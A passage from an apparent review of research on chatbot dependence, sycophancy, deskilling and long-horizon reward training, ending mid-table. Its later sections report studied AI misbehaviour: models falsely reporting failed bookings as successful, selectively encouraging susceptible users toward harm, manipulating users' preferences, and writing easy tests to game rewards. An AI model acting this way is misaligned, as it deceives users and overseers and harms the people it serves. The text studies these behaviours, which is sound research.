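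Only some effects of repeated use amount to dependence, meaning reliance that a user finds hard to reduce or that weakens the user's own abilities or relationships. Whether these effects are harmful depends on who is judging.

Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as harm only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By that standard, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. They treat deference the same way, since adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide.

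By that standard, a programmer who never cared about debugging may have lost nothing, but her employer might disagree. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) worry about debugging skills because people need them to check AI-written code. If she can't do that, whoever uses the software is left with the bugs she misses. Denton and colleagues also count losses to society, such as people adding less to shared knowledge because they no longer learn things the slow way.

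Attachment is the hardest kind of dependence to classify, because missing someone is also a normal part of friendship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together. It is a warning sign when users want the AI more but enjoy it less and get no other benefit from it.

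### Four weeks with a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. At the end, participants felt slightly less lonely on average but socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

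Participants who chatted longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than others who had started with similar scores. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup. The range of use was also narrow, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum of about 28.

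The voices were randomly assigned. Among people who chatted for the same amount of time, those with either voice reported less emotional dependence than those who typed, and those with the expressive voice reported the least, even though the team had designed it to be more engaging. The differences were about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. However, people chatted longer with the expressive voice (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. Comparing people at equal usage leaves out any harm the voice caused by leading them to chat longer.

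*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined the same trial with an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. It looked at about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for signs of affective use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most of these users showed any given sign rarely or never. The signs came up regularly among the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most heavy users changed little over the study period, while small groups came to show the signs more often or less often.

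An average over all users can therefore miss a serious problem in a few. The trial was also poorly suited to finding such people, because only 981 of its 2,539 recruits finished. It is unknown whether the rest dropped out because they were bored, busy or worried about their own use.

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth directly. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user by joking, claiming feelings, sharing "personal" details and showing interest in the person. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

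In the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A developer who collects ratings from first conversations would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Collecting them in the fourth week instead would weaken the reward for warmth but not reverse it.

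Attachment, by contrast, increased. People reported more sadness when conversations ended if their chatbot was relationship-seeking (a difference of 6 points out of 100). This sadness grew over the month, especially with the warm versions, and most of the growth came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. Over the same month, they felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Those with relationship-seeking versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points.

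Self-reports can mislead, so the team gave people the option of saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time and earned them nothing. Forty-four percent did. The odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once, a month earlier, though the researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random. People said goodbye to the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions at similar rates overall.

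In the trial, 23.0 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a profile that Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. Over time, about 68 percent of participants wanted the chatbot more and about 41 percent liked it less, so 28 percent would show both by chance if the two trends were unrelated. The 23.0 percent is therefore no evidence that wanting and liking tended to move in opposite directions.

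The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more developed this profile. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, about one more did for every 11.

After four weeks, relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who had discussed emotional topics scored slightly lower on emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed politics were somewhat better off and those who discussed emotional topics were no worse off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere,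 rather than harming them directly.

Luettgau and colleagues found that participants gained no more on average from one session of personal advice than from a chat about hobbies. Because this average could hide harm to some people and benefit to others, they also checked how many people got worse. Two to three weeks later, between 6 and 8 percent had developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the usual clinical cutoff, or had clearly worsened, with about the same rates in every group. Over 60 percent of people followed the advice, even when it concerned serious problems or was hard to undo. One conversation with GPT-4o apparently did little harm, but people would have followed bad advice about as readily as good advice.

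### Three weeks of agreement

The trials above varied warmth, voice and topic. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how much the chatbot agreed with users. It studied over three weeks the question that Cheng and colleagues had studied in single conversations. The trial assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations in that time, choosing from 16 topics about a person doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

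At the start, people are usually more inclined to take personal problems to friends and family than to a chatbot. That gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The effect size was $d = 0.19$, where $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-life social contact, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 ($d = 0.20$).

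The effect is small. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Most other measures showed no detectable difference, including time spent with other people, feeling understood by them, willingness to admit being wrong, and emotional well-being. The team had registered social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so that result especially needs repeating.

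Because the trial compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, it could separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism, which the earlier experiments could not do. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead them to blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral one did. This suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the critical replies. But the neutral chatbot was unusually reserved, because a second pass by the language model removed any affirming words from its replies. Ordinary assistants affirm people a good deal, so moving from one of them to the sycophantic version would probably have a smaller effect.

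Ibrahim and colleagues think an agreeable chatbot makes people less satisfied with their friends because people compare the two. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. A separate experiment with 592 people fits this explanation. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem ($d = 0.18$), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough ($d = 0.26$).

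The team then let another 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabeled, for three turns each and pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

These results match the critics' argument more closely than any others in this literature, because people prefer a style of reply in a short comparison that has a negative effect over three weeks. Collecting ratings later would not necessarily fix the problem. Kirk and colleagues' participants tired of warmth, but Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went by, even though it remembered nothing from earlier sessions. A developer who waited three weeks to collect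 ratings would still have rewarded that chatbot, and the negative effect appeared only when researchers asked about the rest of the person's life.

### Working without the assistant

People can lose a skill they have stopped practicing, or never acquire it because an assistant did the practice for them. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the first deskilling and the second never-skilling. Experiments on never-skilling are easier to run, since they need only a new task and an hour.

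In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction or reading problems. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip a problem at any time. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

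| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overestimates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The second experiment instead screened participants with a short test beforehand, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

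What people asked the assistant for seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers, and 27 percent to get hints or clarification. Those who mainly got answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who mainly got hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who had never had the assistant.

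People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. A third group, 12 percent, had the assistant but said they ignored it. They solved 89 percent of the problems, against 77 percent for people who never had an assistant, although both groups had worked alone. The only plausible explanation is that those who ignored the assistant were already more able or more motivated, a difference that the three easy problems on the first test failed to detect. Some of the gap between answer-seekers and hint-seekers may have the same cause.

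Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. The group that had access to it scored 17 percent lower, nearly two letter grades ($d = 0.74$), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions.

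The researchers watched every screen recording and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Handed over the whole task | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
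| Handed over more and more as they went along | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it fix one bug after another | 24% | 31 minutes |

With 26 developers spread over six patterns, each average covers only a handful of people, and they again chose their own approach. Even so, most of the patterns took about the same time while scores ranged from 24 to 86 percent, so the time someone spends with an assistant is a poor guide to what they learn.

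In both studies, people with the assistant may have done worse because they had practiced less, not because they had lost any skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes, so their results can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing a helpful tool halfway through. In the second experiment, the comparison group lost a sidebar too, but it held only solutions they had already seen.

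Evidence from longer periods is harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes data in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams where they couldn't. Assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer learners practice differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with using AI, but its tests do not establish that AI caused the change.

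Some designs help people learn. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and coauthors in which high school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor reduced the harm. Denton and colleagues add that tutoring software from before generative AI improved learning. The loss of skill therefore depends on what the assistant does when someone asks for the answer, and training can change that behavior.

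### Do people use chatbots more than they mean to?

People can become less skilled or more attached without having present bias. Liu and colleagues' participants had no reason to limit their use of the assistant, since they didn't know it would be taken away and earned the same regardless of what they solved. Shen and Tamkin told the developers in their study to finish as fast as they could, so it was sensible for the developers to choose speed, however little they learned.

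Kirk and colleagues' dependency profile doesn't fit present bias well either, because the immediate pleasure is fading. Habits can also form without it.

Signs of present bias would be people using a chatbot more than they had planned or predicted, and accepting or even paying for limits on their own use. The trials by Fang, Kirk and Ibrahim and their colleagues gave participants a fixed schedule of conversations and measured how they felt, so the trials can't show whether people would have broken their own plans. Fang and colleagues also used a questionnaire about compulsive use, and the average score after the first week was near the bottom of the scale. But people who overestimate their self-control may not recognize the problem when they answer a questionnaire.

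The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a suitable test on social media in *Digital Addiction*, a study of about 2,000 American adults in 2020. They separated habit from failures of self-control with a different intervention for each. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, describes the design in three-week periods.

To measure habit, Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group \$2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use in the third period. Their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, a sign of habit. The researchers had also told people about the payments three weeks ahead. Someone who understood their own habit would have started cutting down at once to make the money easier to earn later. The researchers concluded that people pay little attention to how habits form.

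To measure self-control, they gave another random group a phone feature for setting daily limits on each app, which people usually couldn't override right away. Limits were optional, and someone happy with their own use would have had no reason to set one. Yet people with the feature cut their use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, according to REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction*. Other evidence in the study suggests that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

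That percentage doesn't apply to chatbots. People open a feed mostly to pass the time, but they often open a chatbot to get something done, and an hour spent understanding code is different from an hour spent having a chatbot fix it. A chatbot version of the test would need to count kinds of request instead of minutes. The test might look like this for the student with homework.

| Question | Social media | Homework chatbot |
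|---|---|---|
| Do people do more than they plan? | Compare predicted with actual screen time | On Sunday, ask how many finished answers they will request that week, then count |
| Do they want to be stopped? | Offer daily limits on each app | Offer a setting that blocks finished answers until the next day |
| Does use today lead to more tomorrow? | Pay people to cut down, then stop paying | Pay people to ask only for hints, then stop paying |

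Neither result alone would be enough to show present bias. Students might request more answers than they predicted because the homework turned out to be harder, so the test would have to run for many weeks and compare easy weeks with hard ones. Low demand for the block would not rule out present bias, since students who don't foresee their bias would see no need for it. If students regularly exceeded their predictions and also gave up money to block finished answers, present bias would be the best explanation.

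If the students predicted their requests correctly and turned down the block even when it was free, present bias would be unlikely. They might have decided that the time saved was worth the lost learning, or not known how much they were losing. To find out which, researchers could give all the students a short test without the chatbot, show half of them, chosen at random, their scores, and see whether that half started asking for hints.

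## Rewarding whole interactions instead of single replies

If judgments of single replies miss what happens later, developers could reward later outcomes instead. Anderson and colleagues want developers to score whole series of exchanges by delayed outcomes such as clarity, regret and progress toward the user's goals. Researchers have developed several ways to train on longer stretches of conversation. Some also compared copies of one model trained on single replies with copies trained on longer stretches, which isn't possible when testing finished assistants.

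### Comparing complete conversations

A chatbot that gets a vague question can answer it or ask for details. A rater who sees only that turn can't tell whether asking was worthwhile, which depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses that reply. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) therefore had a judge read two complete conversations with the same starting point and choose the better one.

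Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that the judge prefers a conversation held by policy $\pi$ to one held by policy $\pi'$. Training looks for the policy whose worst matchup is as good as possible:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Every policy wins half the time against itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50 percent. A policy that guarantees 50 percent against every rival is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players use it, neither could do better by switching. The judge gives only one verdict on the whole conversation, so the algorithm evaluates each reply by estimating how likely the judge is to prefer the finished conversation given that reply.

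In the main test, one small language model played a teacher and another played a student with preferences, such as liking discussions and disliking lectures. Gemini Ultra, a much larger Google model, acted as the judge and compared the finished lessons. As a baseline, the team trained other copies of the teacher on choices between single replies, and told the judge to consider how each reply would affect the overall conversation. The table shows how often the judge preferred lessons by the first teacher named.

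| Matchup | Teacher with 770 million parameters | Teacher with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on whole conversations against RLHF on single replies | 55% | 82% |
| New algorithm against RLHF on whole conversations | 71% | 86% |

The top row is the better test of the longer horizon, because both teachers learned by RLHF and differed only in the unit of judgment. The longer horizon had a slight advantage for the smaller model and a large one for the bigger model.

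Lang and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the judge still chose between two replies, but only after seeing each conversation continued to its end. With a smaller model as judge, RLHF on these choices did no better than RLHF on ordinary single-reply choices, and lost 59 percent of its matchups against RLHF on whole conversations. One explanation they offer is that such estimates go out of date, because they are based on how the teacher would have continued before training, and training changes that. The two-night homework example had the same problem, since labels based on the current assistant led to the right behavior only after several rounds.

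These results don't show that anyone learned more. The student was a language model, and the judge's instructions described a good lesson by qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clear explanations and active participation. The judge saw more of the interaction than a per-response rater would, but it still rated it immediately.

### Predicting the outcome from each reply

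Companies often have records of how conversations ended, but no one to compare them in pairs. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this case. Its example, from Meta, is an assistant that suggests messages for a business to send to a customer. Staff can send, edit or ignore each suggestion. The reward is 1 if the customer does what the business wants, such as buying something or leaving contact details, and 0 otherwise.

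The developer first deploys the current assistant, whose policy is $\pi$, and records its conversations. Each reply then gets a score based on the rewards $r$ that came after it:

$$G_i = \sum_{j\ge 0} \gamma^{\,j}\, r_{i+j+1}.$$

If the customer buys right after a reply, that reply scores 1, the one before it scores $\gamma$, and the one before that scores $\gamma^2$. Every reply in a conversation without a sale scores 0. The developer trains a model, $Q^\pi$, to predict these scores from the conversation so far and the reply. The developer then uses $Q^\pi$ as the reward model in ordinary single-reply RLHF, deploys the improved assistant, $\pi'$, and repeats the process.

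Jiang and colleagues prove that improving single replies in this way can't make the whole conversation worse. If in every situation $s$ the new policy's replies $a$ score at least as well on average as the old policy's,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

then the new policy's expected total from any starting point is at least as high. Using the new policy for one turn and the old one afterward is no worse than using the old one throughout. By the same argument, using it for two turns is no worse than using it for one, and so on to the end. Jiang and colleagues say this is a classic result. Their contribution is to show that developers can apply it with the software they already use for single replies.

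This method scores single replies in a way that takes the future into account, but it bases its forecasts on recorded outcomes instead of a rater's judgment. It needs varied data, because $Q^\pi$ is unreliable for kinds of reply that the assistant has rarely given. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the tone, length and emoji use of the assistant's replies while collecting conversations. They report no experimental results, though Meta was testing the assistant on live traffic when they wrote.

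The reward in this example measures the business's success, so a customer who signs up for a kitchen they can't afford counts the same as one who is happy with the purchase for years.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal, the reward is

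$$\text{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big].$$

The score $R^*$ adds a measure of how well the conversation achieved the goal to another language model's rating of how engaging it was, then subtracts a penalty for length. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the researchers simulated at most three turns ahead.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides complete code that also changes capital letters and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Another reply asks what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the complete code. The question did better in simulated continuations of the conversation, because it led to code that worked as the user intended.

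Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of task, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. The table compares one of the trained versions with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask follow-up questions.

| Task and measure | Original | Instructed to ask | Trained on simulated futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
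| Code passing its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Documents' similarity to a target text, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

On the document task, the team also trained versions on immediate rewards alone. One used the same reward components as $R^*$ but included no future turns. It did worse than the versions that included one to three future turns, so the longer horizon itself seems to have helped, at least with simulated users.

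The trained assistant also did better with real users. In a study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Users of the trained assistant rated their satisfaction 17.6 percent higher and spent 10.4 percent less time than users of the original. Ratings of the original fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the trained assistant rose. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But these were still immediate ratings, and nobody checked whether the documents achieved their purpose.

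Training also made the assistant ask for clarification more often than necessary. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent before training. But it answered only 72 percent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 percent.

Simulated hindsight in the shopping experiments protected against flattery because the conversation couldn't affect the outcome the judge saw. Wu and colleagues' method has only part of that protection. It checks a mathematics answer against a fixed solution, which flattery can't change. But the simulated user reads every reply, and the engagement score depends on how the conversation sounds.

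### Using scarce long-term feedback

A student who uses a chatbot on ten nights can give ten thumbs-up but has only one exam result. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, use the plentiful feedback for most of the learning and save the scarce feedback for a few important choices. They want to maximize a long-term reward $r^{L2}$, which depends on a whole sequence of situations $x$ and actions $a$:

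$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r^{L2}\big],\qquad r^{L2}\sim p\big(r^{L2}\mid (x_1,a_1),\ldots,(x_T,a_T)\big).$$

Learning a whole assistant from $r^{L2}$ would require too many users. The method therefore uses short-term feedback to train a small family of assistants, which might differ in how they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. A second policy then learns from long-term feedback which assistant to give each kind of user. In a numerical example, short-term feedback can determine 49 of a model's 50 parameters. Learning only the last one from long-term feedback requires about 98 percent less of that data, which Rastogi and colleagues say could shorten its collection from years to weeks.

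They tested the method in three simulations. In one, a language model played users such as a child or an expert for five turns, and a second model then judged whether the user was satisfied. Choosing the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness for each user gave better conversations than any fixed balance. Training only for the best single replies could make whole conversations worse, because some replies were acceptable on their own but led to harm over five turns. In the other two simulations, of restaurant and video recommendations, the method lowered immediate relevance or clicks somewhat, but users returned more often.

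For the homework student, developers could use thumbs-up data to train several versions of the assistant, from one that answers at once to one that insists on hints, and then use exam results to decide which version each kind of student gets. But they could only choose among the versions they had trained, so if every version flattered students about their work, this method wouldn't fix that. The method also assumes that each new situation is independent of earlier choices, so it doesn't represent a student who becomes less able to use hints after a week of being given answers.

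All the long-term rewards in these tests were simulated, and most represented weekly return rates or subscription renewals. Rastogi and colleagues call the return rate a more reliable indicator of satisfaction than clicks. That may be true of video recommendations, but not necessarily of homework help.

### Learning from one late result

Training on late outcomes brings back the credit assignment problem. Suppose the homework assistant chooses at random between an answer and a hint each night. Using the earlier long-run totals, an answer is worth $-2$ and a hint 1, so each choice changes a student's total by 3. A simple method credits every reply with the student's whole total, which also reflects the choices on the other nine nights. To estimate the effect of the first night's reply with a standard error of 1 point, a developer would need about 81 students. With 100 nights, the number would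 be about 890. If luck on the exam added noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, even the ten-night case would take about 480 students. A judge who could forecast the effects correctly would need only one pair of replies.

Experiments with AI agents show how much this problem can hurt performance. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text, such as finding an object, cooling it and putting it away. A common training method, GRPO, gives every step in an attempt the same credit, based on the final outcome. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), an agent trained this way succeeded on 84.1 percent of short tasks but only 64.7 percent of long ones. An agent that got credit for reaching milestones succeeded on 95.1 percent of short tasks and 90.0 percent of long ones. *RELACE* (2026) estimates after the fact how much each action contributed,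 and beat GRPO by 18.5 percentage points overall with a small model.

These methods work because an agent can attempt the same household task thousands of times, and a program can check each result. Nobody can rerun a student's semester to see how a different reply on the third night would have changed it. Household tasks also have natural milestones, but it isn't clear what would count as a milestone for advice about a marriage. A developer who picked the wrong ones would again be rewarding a short-term substitute for the long-term outcome.

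Simulated users avoid the wait and the need for thousands of real people. But an error in a simulated user does more damage in training than in testing. If the simulated student always catches up before the exam, a test will overrate an assistant that gives answers, while training will teach other assistants to give answers too. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training on real conversations, but they have to deploy each new version to real customers before knowing how well it works.

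### Choosing the outcome to reward

A longer horizon helps only if the developer measures something that reflects the user's interests. Suppose the student is 95 percent likely to come back the next night after getting an answer but only 80 percent likely after getting a hint. Over ten nights, an assistant that always gives answers would average 8.0 visits, compared with 4.5 for one that always gives hints. The other rows of the table assume a student who comes every night.

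| What the developer rewards | Only answers | Only hints |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit felt on the night | 60 | 10 |
| Visits over ten nights | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Effect on the exam | −80 | 0 |
| Both the nightly benefit and the exam | −20 | 10 |

Rewarding visits favors giving answers over hints, especially when visits are counted over a longer period. The two assistants differ by only 0.15 expected visits after one night, but by about 3.5 over ten nights. A student who learns the material from hints may also need the assistant less, which would reduce visits further. As Anderson and colleagues put it, retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better.

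Rewarding an assistant only for exam results can also favor the wrong reply. If giving the answer lowered the exam payoff by 3 instead of 8, the answer would be worth 3 overall and a hint only 1. The assistant would still give hints, because they lead to better exam results, and students would do extra work for a gain too small to justify it.

Recommender systems had this problem earlier. A platform that optimizes each recommendation for clicks will favor clickbait. Users gradually lose trust in its recommendations, but a system that optimizes only one step ahead ignores that loss. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and show that clickbait is a losing strategy when the system optimizes over a longer horizon. They add that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

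This works for clickbait, because disappointed users eventually click less and the harm shows up in the measure, but not for harms that keep people coming back. Allcott and colleagues attributed part of social media use to self-control problems, and a system that maximizes return visits would count that use as success.

Chatbots may have similar patterns. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations among unusually heavy users, and people already absorbed in a conversation may both stay longer and invite such replies. But rewarding an assistant for long conversations would reinforce these messages whenever they do prolong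 a conversation.

### Rewarding an assistant for changing the user

Even a direct measure of satisfaction can go wrong over a long horizon, because an assistant can raise it by changing what satisfies the user. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. For an assistant that maximizes her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might work better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her diet, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

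To analyze such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change over time. Let $\theta_t$ be the user's state of mind at step $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let $R_{\theta_t}$ be how the user in that state rates what happens. If $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the assistant's action, a system that adds up each moment's ratings maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1)+\cdots+R_{\theta_T}(s_T,a_T)\big].$$

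The assistant's actions affect $\theta_t$ as well as $s_t$, so the assistant can increase the sum by serving the user better or by making the user easier to please. In a simple example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The ratings add up to zero over two steps, but over any longer horizon, the policy that maximizes the sum is to convert him.

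Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where influence permanently changes the user's state of mind. If the average rating after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always have an incentive to make the change. Over enough later steps, the higher ratings will outweigh any ratings lost in making it.

Lengthening the horizon therefore has opposing effects. It allows influence that takes many steps and leaves more time for that influence to be rewarded. But it can also discourage influence that eventually lowers the ratings, as clickbait can. No horizon length removes every incentive to influence people in ways they wouldn't want.

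Changing which version of the user does the rating doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages some unwanted influence or is impractically cautious. One judges the whole interaction by the user's final state of mind, which leaves the assistant free to shape that state. Using the initial state instead can lock people into preferences they would have outgrown. A safer objective allows a policy only if every possible version of the user would rate it at least as highly as having no assistant, but sometimes the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

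Experiments show that training on user feedback can produce manipulation even in very short conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations where the model replied only once or twice. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users disliked hearing about failures, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

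In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by things such as drugs or theft. Most users rated sound advice highly, but some gave high ratings when the model encouraged them to give in to the temptation. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

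The countermeasures sometimes made things worse. Adding safety examples, even up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The team also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

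Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the results don't show how often real users would reward it. The results also aren't evidence that longer horizons make manipulation worse. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, the team saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, and they attribute this to unstable training. For now, the case against long horizons rests mainly on Carroll and colleagues' theory.

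The therapist experiment suggests one advantage of paid raters. The model could target susceptible users because it had information about the people who would rate it. A model usually has none about a paid rater, so it can learn only the kinds of flattery that work on raters in general.

### Judging one step at a time with foresight

*MONA*, the method from Google DeepMind, takes the opposite approach to rewarding whole interactions. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all later steps. MONA replaces that sum with an overseer's opinion, so the model learns to choose the action $a$ in situation $s_t$ that maximizes

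$$r^{I}(s_t,a)+r^{A}(s_t,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may think as far ahead as they like, but must not base $r^A$ on what the action actually led to.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if it passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs earned a high measured reward but did badly on tests it hadn't written. The version trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, because it got no credit for writing tests that made the next step easier. Ordinary training also produced multi-step cheating in two other settings, and MONA prevented it.

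An assistant rewarded for a month of ratings on its homework help could gain by keeping a student dependent in the first week, because the student would then be more grateful for answers in the fourth. Under MONA, the first week's replies get no credit for the fourth week's ratings and score highly only if the overseer thinks they will help the student. The assistant can still gain by misleading or flattering the overseer.

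The DeepMind team ranks possible sources of the overseer's score from safest to riskiest. The table applies this ranking to a teacher scoring a hint.

| What the score depends on | How the teacher would score a hint |
|---|---|
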